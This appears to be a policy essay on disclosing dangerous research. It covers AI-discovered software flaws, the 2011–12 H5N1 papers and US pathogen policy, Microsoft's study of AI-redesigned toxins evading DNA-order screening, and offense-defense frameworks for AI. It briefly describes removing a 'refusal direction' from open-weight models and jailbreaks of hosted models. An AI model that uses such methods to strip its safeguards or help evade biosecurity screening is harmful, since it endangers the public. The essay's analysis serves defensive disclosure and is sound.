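The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

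Finding the flaws was faster than patching them, and more than 99% of those the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the project. For some of these, Anthropic published only a hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by the time it published the hash. This lets a finder prove priority without helping attackers, and AI researchers could do the same with a jailbreak.

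Anthropic said it would publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, allowing 90 days for a fix and 45 for installation. For a flaw it reported on 7 April, the day of the announcement, that period ended on 20 August. Eight days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic found nearly as good at writing exploits. The head start was therefore just long enough for one full round of disclosure, but too short for flaws that partners found in the summer.

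How much a head start helps also depends on who gets it. Large companies have staff to run the model and fix what it finds, but many open-source projects don't. PHP got some help earlier in 2026, when Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, worked with the PHP Foundation to scan PHP with Claude Mythos. But the Foundation credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz with showing how serious the 2024 problem was.

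Some companies sell early warning of software flaws. Searchlight Cyber, which found a serious flaw in the website software WordPress in July, says its customers knew about it more than two days before the public advisory and patch. The warning protected them, but people who couldn't pay had to wait, and each additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely.

### From patch to attack in 90 minutes

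WordPress released its patch on 17 July. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

A patch helps attackers find the vulnerability it fixes. They compare the old program with the new one, find the lines that changed and work out what mistake the change corrects. If the new version checks the length of a message, for example, the old one probably mishandled messages that were too long. This used to take an expert days or weeks. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues automated part of it with software that produced exploits from patches for five Microsoft programs, but it could handle only certain kinds of mistake. Current AI models can read almost any code, propose an explanation for a change and test it.

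Attacks were already getting faster before AI sped them up further. The security firm Mandiant put the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation at 63 days in 2018–19 and five days in 2023, when AI models were much weaker than they are now.

The change weakens the reasoning behind Project Zero's extra 30 days. Withholding a technical explanation until users have installed a patch helps less if attackers can use a model to write the explanation from the patch. Protection that users don't have to install themselves becomes more important. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) says the company released firewall rules for WordPress on the same day as the patch.

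AI also makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret while the vendor works on a patch. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders would discover 5.7% of them within a year. At that rate, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw during a 90-day wait is about 1.4%. Two groups reported the PHP flaw on the same day, a third followed within two weeks, and Chainguard found it in one night. These finders weren't fully independent, since Calif was working in OpenAI's programme and Chainguard had received a tip. Still, 1.4% now looks far too low for a widely used program that many people are scanning with similar models.

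AI has also given maintainers more work, which weakens the case for shorter deadlines. Between 1 July and 21 October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A 30-day deadline would put the most pressure on teams like this one, and a rushed patch can leave part of the flaw open. Shorter deadlines would work better if companies that find flaws with AI sent a tested patch with each report.

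### An owner, a fix and a way to deliver it

These rules only work if somebody is responsible for the software. In April 2026 cPanel, which makes software for managing web servers, patched a flaw that attackers had apparently been using since 23 February. webhosting.today (2026) cites an industry source who said that cPanel had received a report about two weeks before the patch and first replied that nothing was wrong. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) says updates were ready about 28 hours after the company confirmed a reproducible report. Both accounts can be true if cPanel counted only from when it confirmed the report. CERT/CC's deadline runs from the first report, so a company can't delay it by disputing the flaw.

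The owner must also be able to fix the flaw. PHP's developers knew about theirs for two years without agreeing on a fix. HAWK's weakness was in its mathematics, and its designers withdrew it, which they could do because nobody depended on it. If the owner can neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the system, the deadline still forces publication, but users learn only that they are in danger.

Finally, the fix has to reach the people who need it. cPanel says more than 98% of its servers worldwide now run an updated version. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes a harder case. Because PHP reaches users through so many distributors and products, operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Open-weight AI models don't meet this condition, which is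 one reason software's rules may not fit AI.

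## The bird flu papers and the rules for dual-use biology

When biologists learn how a pathogen could become more dangerous, a 90-day wait before publishing won't produce a fix, because no vendor can patch a virus, and better vaccines and surveillance usually take years. Biologists have therefore argued less about when to publish than about how much to publish, and whether anyone should do the experiment at all. In late 2011, scientists and governments had to answer these questions quickly about two studies of the bird flu virus H5N1.

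### A request to leave out the methods

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them, but nearly 60% of the people with confirmed infections by 2011 had died. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, separately altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

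The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. Nobody had known before this research whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, according to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), so the result was an important warning. But the manuscripts also contained enough detail for others to make such a virus. The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The government announced this nonbinding advice on 20 December in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011).

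The board separated the finding from its method and data, as AI researchers can also do. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference that September, so redaction could keep the details secret but not the fact that such a virus was possible. His team "grudgingly agreed" to revise the paper while disagreeing with the advice, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. A scientist quoted in Zimmer's *should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* objected that the results enabled only more experiments, and that other virologists needed the details to find out what controls transmission.

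On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They kept extending it, and it lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The pause addressed the risk of a laboratory accident releasing a virus, which redacting papers didn't reduce.

### Why selected scientists never got the details

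The board's plan depended on gated access. NIH said the government was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, but three months later there was still no such system.

Someone would have had to decide who qualified to receive the details. Scientists tracking H5N1 in countries where it was circulating, such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, were among those with the clearest need. A list of trusted American and European laboratories would have left out many of the people best placed to use the information, but every additional recipient would have made a leak more likely. No international body had the authority to vet applicants or punish anyone who passed the details on.

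The law made sharing even harder. American export controls generally exempt openly published research, but that exemption might not apply to details the authors withheld, so sending those details to a colleague abroad could require a licence. If a government agency kept a copy, people could request it under freedom-of-information law. Under a 1985 policy, the government's main way to restrict the results of basic research was to classify them, which would have excluded nearly all the foreign scientists the plan was meant to reach.

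Redaction also threatened a framework that countries had adopted earlier in 2011 for sharing flu samples in return for better access to vaccines and other benefits. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples in 2007 because it thought it got too little back. On 30 December, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the new research could undermine the framework, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *h5n1 transmissable research key documents at 1 jan 2012* (2012). A country that supplied samples might well object if the US government then decided which of that country's scientists could read the results.

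In 2012, officials were trying to create an entire system for gated access when two papers were already finished and awaiting publication. Researchers have since arranged gated access for some biosecurity data before publishing.

### A divided reversal

At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, a group of mostly flu specialists concluded that nobody could set up controlled access quickly enough. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that WHO advised publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented further data at the meeting and then revised their manuscripts.

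The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. It read the new versions, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. All its members now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

The two sides disagreed about what Fouchier had made. The majority thought none of his altered viruses was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the paper wouldn't help anyone cause harm soon. The minority thought some of the viruses could spread and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain, so the paper could be misused immediately. The majority accepted that information that would let a reader make a virus with both properties would be a problem, and asked Fouchier not to add any.

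Kawaoka thought the board had changed its mind because it better understood the work's value for public health. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that the organisers had planned the March meeting to produce that outcome. The new evidence was substantial, but the plan for controlled access had also collapsed, so members could no longer recommend redaction on the assumption that health officials would still get the details.

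The board's rule was to support open publication unless the information "could be directly misused to pose a significant and near-term risk", or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. The near-term test is a poor fit for publication, which nobody can reverse. A paper that was useless to an amateur in 2012 stays in print while laboratory techniques become cheaper and easier. The refusal paper raised the same problem.

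The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence, because it held that sending the manuscript to an American journal counted as exporting sensitive technology under European rules. He argued that the rules exempted basic research, but applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in 2015, without settling whether he had needed a licence. A government could therefore claim power over a paper through export law, even though the American board could only give advice.

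### Warnings, vaccines and accidents

The majority supported publication mainly because it would help surveillance. If health officials know which changes help H5N1 spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from birds, pigs and people, and prepare vaccines sooner. The minority replied that the virus might acquire different changes in nature, so attention to the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. They also argued that surveillance in 2012 was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

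H5N1 has since spread to American dairy cattle. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counts 41 confirmed human cases linked to dairy herds since 2024 and notes that researchers are looking for genetic changes that might help the virus spread between people. The majority had this kind of monitoring in mind. But GAO doesn't report that the 2012 papers have led to an early warning, so the benefit remains plausible but unproven.

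Experts are similarly divided on vaccines. Seven of the eight GAO interviewed said that research that gives pathogens new or stronger traits had advanced knowledge, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One of the others argued that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that a dangerous change made in a laboratory may never appear in nature. The virologist Barclay, a supporter of the research, argues more broadly in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research* that tracing the steps by which an animal virus could start spreading between people helps health systems prepare.

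Critics worry about both misuse and accidents. A published method may help a terrorist directly, but it raises the risk of accidents only indirectly, by encouraging more laboratories to repeat or extend the work. GAO found broad agreement that the research carries both risks. The literature it reviewed did not definitively trace any outbreak to such work, although some sources consider a laboratory accident a possible origin of COVID-19. Because a single accident could start a pandemic, a few decades without a confirmed outbreak are less reassuring than they would be for most kinds of research.

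### From the Fink report to the 2026 policy

Biologists had known for years that experiments like these would raise a problem. In 2001, researchers reported a mousepox virus that could defeat vaccination, and others feared that someone might do the same with smallpox. The US National Research Council then formed a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, lists seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before they begin. They are experiments that would:

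- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen escape detection
- make a biological agent or toxin usable as a weapon

The Fink report recommended that local biosafety committees review these experiments, and it left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also proposed the advisory board that later reviewed the H5N1 papers. Those studies fell under at least two of the seven headings, but in 2011 no general US policy required anyone to assess the risk of misuse before the government funded them.

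On 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers, the government issued its first such policy. Federal agencies had to review research on 15 listed pathogens and toxins if it might have any of seven effects, similar to Fink's seven categories. If nothing else reduced the risk enough, an agency could ask for redaction, classify the work or withdraw funding. In February 2013 the government published a draft policy for universities and a framework for funding decisions, as Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013) reported. The final university policy, issued in 2014, required institutions to set up their own review committees.

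That October, after a series of mishaps at federal laboratories, the government also stopped funding some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in 2017, when a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing the riskiest proposals.

The 2024 policy merged these rules and, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), extended special review to more studies. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus but complained that the public would learn too little about the research under review. Universities had until 6 May 2025 to prepare, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace the policy. On 7 May, the day after the universities' deadline, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew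 the agency's instructions for following it.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven effects and could seriously harm society. The seven effects are essentially those the 2012 policy used to decide which research needed review, but the new policy covers any biological agent instead of a fixed list.

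| Rule | Before funding | During the experiment | At publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 (advice only) | No new check | Local committees review the seven kinds of experiment before they start | Scientists and journals decide |
| Federal policy, 2012 | Agencies review proposals on 15 agents | Agencies review current projects and agree precautions | Agencies can ask for redaction or classify the work |
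| University policy, 2014 | Universities tell the funder about risky work | University committees review the work and its precautions | The precautions can cover how researchers share results |
| Health department framework, 2017 | A panel reviews the riskiest proposals | Funders can attach conditions | No separate check |
| Merged policy, 2024 | Researchers, universities and agencies review more proposals | Researchers keep checking for new risks | The precautions can cover how researchers share results |
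| Current policy, 2026 | A ban on the most dangerous work, and outside review of borderline proposals | Researchers stop and report within 24 hours if the work may fall under the ban | A plan can require early notice to journals, which may add their own review |

The 2026 policy relies mostly on decisions made before and during an experiment. At publication, it calls for authors to describe their precautions if a journal requests this, and suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review. It also counts an "information hazard" among the harms that can make research dangerous, so reviewers can consider, before work starts, what a future paper might reveal. Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

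### Reviewing the work before there is a paper

Reformers concluded that review at submission comes too late. The board wrote in March 2012 that funders and institutions should identify dual-use problems early, rather than when a manuscript is ready to publish. By then the virus exists, several people know how to make it, and reviewers can only choose how much to reveal. Before the work starts, reviewers can ask for a weaker strain, a safer method or a different experiment.

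A later case supports this. In January 2018, a group at the University of Alberta published a paper on recreating horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. A drug company that hoped to develop a better vaccine had funded the work. Critics objected that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. The journal, *PLOS ONE*, had sent the paper to a committee on dual-use research, which decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. But the group had made the virus by 2016 and reported it to a WHO committee that year, so the journal could no longer prevent the experiment.

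American policy wouldn't have required an earlier review, because horsepox wasn't among the 15 agents it covered and the work was Canadian and privately funded. The 2026 policy covers any extinct pathogen, including horsepox, but its funding ban still doesn't apply to private research. Universities that take federal money for the life sciences must now report risky work funded by other sources, so the government can at least find out about it.

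The case for early review applies only partly to AI. Fouchier's laboratory had a dangerous virus to contain even if he never published. With the refusal direction, most of the risk came from publishing, so a review just before publication would have been early enough. Review before the experiment would matter more for projects such as training a model to write exploits, where someone could steal the model before anyone decides whether to release it.

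### Delay, vague wording and lost research

In late 2026 the new system was still incomplete. One passage of the policy gives funding agencies until 17 November to issue guidance to universities, but another gives departments until mid-January. Harvard Medical School's list of changes in research rules, with entries up to 16 November, still showed the policy as a future change and included no NIH guidance on it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps research already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the guidance and a new review body are in place. NIH began suspending such projects in June 2025, so by mid-November 2026 some researchers had waited about 17 months.

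Once the review body is working, it should review each proposal within 90 days where practicable. That wait is reasonable for an experiment that could start a pandemic, but harder to justify for routine work that a university refers as a precaution. The penalties encourage such referrals, because an institution that fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

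The categories leave plenty of room for such caution. Researchers often adapt a human virus to mice so that they can test a vaccine, which changes the species it infects. This counts as dangerous if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and experts can disagree about that. The policy bans the most dangerous research, but a footnote tells readers to weigh the benefit of new medical products against the harm. It is unclear whether a large enough benefit could exempt a project from the ban.

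Lipsitch thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), however, describes the policy as a single clear standard that isn't intended to stop people from doing or publishing basic research.

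The suspensions give some idea of how a broad rule can hold back useful research. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so these projects were unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some antibody research also stopped. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the United States should invest in safe laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat disease.

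A narrower rule has its own weakness. The 2017 panel was supposed to examine only the most dangerous proposals, but critics cited by Reason (2025) say it reviewed just a handful and approved almost all of them. The panel depended on funders to recognise which proposals to send. The 2026 policy tries to correct this by letting the new body audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers say their work isn't dangerous. A narrower rule could also have included such audits, without suspending tuberculosis research.

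## A flaw in DNA-order screening, fixed before it was published

In October 2025 *Science* published a study from Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, which had found that AI could help people get round the checks on orders for custom-made DNA. The researchers used coordinated disclosure, as in software security, and published once updated software was available. They also withheld some of their data and code. *Science* had published Fouchier's bird flu paper in full, but this time a system for gated access was ready.

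### What DNA suppliers check

Biologists who want to study a protein often start by ordering the DNA that encodes it, which a supplier can make and ship within days. Some DNA encodes toxins or parts of dangerous viruses, so many suppliers screen their orders. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a 2026 review, describes two kinds of check. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches for further review. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

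The software flags orders that resemble known toxins. AI programs for designing proteins can rewrite a toxin so that it probably keeps its shape, and perhaps its effect, but its sequence is too different from the original for the software to flag. Scientists use the same programs to design medicines, so suppliers can't treat every unfamiliar protein as a threat.

### Ten months of quiet repairs

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete case for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used a computer to generate thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin and asked DNA suppliers whether their screening software would catch them. The software missed nearly all of them. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* names two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, while The Tech (2025) reports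 four.

Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, saw the paper at the workshop and advised against distributing it, according to The Tech. The researchers shared it privately with a few trusted contacts, some in government. A biosecurity lead at the White House science office called it the first "zero day" (a flaw that defenders don't yet know about) in AI and biosecurity.

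Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a response team like those that handle software flaws. One member was Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. When Beal asked whom they could safely tell, they decided to include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within hours. This rule was sensible because such people could help with the repair and would learn little that they couldn't have found out themselves.

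Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. That fix might have worked only for ricin, so the team extended the test to 62 toxins (most of them under export controls) and ten viral proteins. The researchers generated roughly 70,000 variants of these 72 proteins and tested them on four screening tools, whose makers then improved the software.

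Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw. At the same time, members learned about the repairs and where to get the updated software. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium and works for Twist, said they were grateful that the team had kept the flaw quiet until it knew what to do about it. The first public account, a preprint, followed in December. A supplier outside the consortium might not have heard of the problem until then.

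### What the updated software caught

Before the updates, results varied widely between tools. Wittmann recalled that some flagged barely any of the variants most likely to work as toxins. After the updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of those variants, according to the December 2024 preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

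An attacker has to get past only one supplier, so the weakest tool matters more than the average one. If a tool misses 3% of 1,000 variants, 30 get through. However, the attacker wouldn't know which 30, and each flagged order would give the supplier a reason to investigate the customer.

The team also ran its tests entirely on computers. It used a program to predict each variant's shape and compared that with the original, but nobody made the altered toxins to see whether they worked. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, noted that producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that some of the designs may be impossible to make. The original flaw may therefore have been less dangerous than the number of missed variants suggests. The lack of lab testing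 also makes the 97% figure uncertain, because it leaves out variants that the program judged unlikely to work, and some of those judgements may be wrong.

Researchers have since done a laboratory study with harmless proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that current design programs may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the updated software.

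Their own study, published in July 2026, tested whether the four updated tools could also recognise short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two did so reliably without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers conclude that the updated tools are effective against widely used design programs.

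That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the new test showed. The pieces came only from sequences that the team had generated for the original project and that at least three of the four tools had already caught. The test therefore provides little evidence about the variants that got through the first time, or about newer design programs. Diggans had suggested repeating the original study every six months because the programs it used were already two years old in 2025.

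Screening by resemblance will also fail if AI can design a working toxin that looks like nothing in nature. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would instead predict what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues write that no such system is ready for suppliers to use.

### Deciding what to publish

The repairs took much less time than deciding how to describe them publicly. Wittmann said the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent a year and a half or more working out what to publish and how.

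Some experts advised the researchers that nobody should share such information because misuse could be catastrophic, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. The team submitted a manuscript to *Science* that left out the more sensitive details and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked for some of those details.

The team then considered separately how much each kind of material would help an attacker, which let them include a good deal in the *Science* paper that the preprint had left out. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said biologists had found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity, because it included data.

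The researchers restricted access to the redesigned sequences, the list of which ones the software had flagged, and the code. The sequences would spare an attacker the work of setting up the design programs. The list would help more, since it would also show which sequences had got through. The code would give an attacker the whole process ready-made, which the team thought might help a great deal. But other scientists need the code to reproduce the results or build better screening tools, so withholding it from everyone would have hurt defenders too.

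### Who gets the restricted material

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) handles requests for all three tiers. NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience* describes it as an independent organisation with headquarters in Geneva. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. Applicants need a legitimate reason and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a non-disclosure requirement.

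Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said the process was meant to rule out a few people and let most applicants in. IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons, which they can dispute. That is fairer than Goodfire's process for its removed features, which had no published criteria.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and reviewing requests indefinitely. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* says the agreement also allows material to be released once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. The announcement gives no date or criteria for release. A regular review would help, because people who guard sensitive material have little to gain from releasing it and may be blamed if something goes wrong.

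Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* calls IBBIS a neutral third party. It is neutral in that it belongs to neither a government nor a DNA supplier, but Alexanian is an author of the study, and IBBIS provides its own screening tool. Someone who wants the data to challenge the study or build a competing tool must therefore apply to an organisation with a stake in both. The expert committee and the written reasons reduce this problem, and publishing the number of refusals would reduce it further.

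### The year after publication

There is still little evidence of how well the scheme works, and no count of applications or approvals seems to be public. The July 2026 study placed its data under the same controls, so the scheme has been used at least twice, both times by the same team. Alexanian told Live Science that the scheme was "an experiment", and said in 2025 that IBBIS was talking to other groups about similar arrangements.

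It is also hard to tell how many suppliers use the updated software. Microsoft says suppliers around the world have adopted it, and the consortium had a way to reach its members. But the 2026 study tested the tools and did not check whether suppliers had installed them.

Suppliers also don't have to screen their orders. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that screening would meaningfully reduce the risk only if roughly 80% of commercial suppliers did it and attackers couldn't tell which ones didn't. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter.

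Some laboratories can avoid suppliers by making DNA on their own machines. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), Diggans says that a 2023 US executive order encourages the makers of these machines to check their customers. These checks could stop a suspicious buyer, but they wouldn't catch a dangerous sequence entered after the sale.

### Objections to the gate

Alfonso Valencia, director of life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, thinks the need for secrecy shows how weak the fix is. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025), he argues that the updates worked on the cases tested but don't solve the general problem, and that the researchers withheld their software to stop others from using it to get round the updates.

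The authors agree that the repair is incomplete. But withholding an attack tool doesn't by itself show that a defence is weak. Calif kept its PHP exploit private after the patch was out because many servers were still unpatched. Valencia's point applies better to the list of sequences that got through, which would be harmless if the updated software caught everything.

Gates also slow down honest researchers. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), raises this problem for a broader proposal to put biological data into security levels. In an emergency, even a fair application process could delay urgent research by days. Restricting the Paraphrase material is much easier to justify, since it consists of test sequences and code from one project, and nobody needs them to identify a new virus. The scheme would be harder to defend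 if others extended it to the data that scientists rely on during an outbreak.

The access process may also favour well-known institutions, as the plan for the bird flu papers might have done. NTI's *A framework for managed access to biological AI tools* recommends balancing security against equitable access. IBBIS lets applicants without an institution explain their circumstances, but we would need figures on who applies and who succeeds to know whether a scientist at a little-known laboratory has a fair chance.

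### Why the repair was possible

A small team could reach most of the people who had to fix the flaw. According to IFP, a few suppliers in a few countries make most complex synthetic genes, and the makers of just four screening tools took part in the repair. The suppliers' customers didn't have to install anything. An attacker who designs a toxin on a computer still has to get the DNA made, so a supplier with better software can stop the order even if the design programs are free to download. Removing the refusal direction from an open-weight model doesn't require an order, so there is no supplier who can stop it.

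The defenders could also use the same kind of fix. Their four tools worked differently, but each could be updated to recognise more distant relatives of known toxins. When AI companies were warned about the nonsense-string jailbreaks of 2023, they had no comparable fix.

The consortium and IBBIS, acting as intermediaries, made it easier to trust others with the information. Through the consortium, competing suppliers could learn about the flaw together, without any gaining an advantage. IBBIS could then hold the sensitive material, so *Science* didn't have to choose between printing it and withholding it from other researchers.

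The team also had time, partly through luck. The design programs were open-source, and the team estimated that a competent outsider could have repeated the experiment in hours. The suppliers' software was vulnerable to most of the variants until its makers updated it, and secrecy wouldn't have helped if someone else had published the flaw first. But few people were looking for it in 2023, and turning a design into a working toxin was difficult, so a leak probably wouldn't have led to immediate harm.

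Microsoft's influence and money also helped. Horvitz could call the chief executives of DNA companies, had contacts in the White House and could fund an endowment. A graduate student who found the same flaw would have had none of these. Alexanian wants IBBIS to give AI developers a standard way to send advance warning of a paper to the people who need to respond. The next repair would then depend less on who finds the flaw.

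## Who gains from publication, and what to release

The DNA team could first warn the people who had to repair the flaw. Most researchers can't count on that, so they need a way to judge beforehand whether publishing will help defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed one after the argument over GPT-2. They also doubted that software security's disclosure practices, which many AI researchers had borrowed, would suit AI.

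### What decides who gains

Publication helps attackers less if they already know the result, or would soon discover it or hear it from another attacker. Researchers often also argue that another group is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their question addresses cases where each paper in a series looks harmless compared with the one before. This standard is hard for a single author to follow, because withholding a paper protects nobody if a rival publishes the same result a week later. Conferences and funders can follow it more easily because they can set a rule for many papers at once.

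Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Someone with no technical skill gains little from a page of equations, and an expert could have worked the result out alone. The people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that zone depends on what researchers release. An original idea helps capable attackers who hadn't thought of it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained weights help people who couldn't have paid for the training. Many of the people who gained from the refusal paper could run a program but would never have found the direction themselves.

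Defenders may also know the result already or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defenders are sometimes large technology companies with many AI researchers, who might well have discovered the result without the paper. Defenders also need a fix, and it has to reach the systems at risk. Whether a fix exists can depend on whether the weakness is superficial, like a missing check in a program, or part of how the system works. Whether it reaches those systems can also depend on whether one company can install it for everybody or thousands of people each have to do something.

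The framework doesn't weight these factors, so two careful people can apply it and disagree. It also leaves out scientific benefits unrelated to security, which may make a paper worth publishing even if it helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

### Why software's rules may not fit AI

Both sides of the argument over releasing GPT-2 used ideas from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt the model, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Richard Socher of Salesforce released a similar model in full and compared this to information security, where researchers need access to a dangerous tool to guard against it.

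Shevlane and Dafoe thought the arguments for disclosing flaws worked for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Another reason was that attackers may well find the flaw anyway, since programs contain so many.

These facts don't hold everywhere. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have required owners to change their locks by hand. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

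Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend against than software because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used synthetic speech to pose as a chief executive on the phone. Nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice. Detectors may not solve the problem either. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news, filtered its articles through their own detector. The articles that passed were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

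This argument fits GPT-2 better than it fits the refusal direction. Refusal is part of a machine, so a developer can at least try to rebuild it. But the known fixes are weak and can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,000 computers around the world running openly available AI models outside the safeguards that platform providers normally apply. A jailbreak of a hosted model is much closer to a software flaw, since the model's developer can fix it. How to disclose a flaw therefore depends more on whether the model is hosted or downloaded than on whether the flaw is in AI or in ordinary software.

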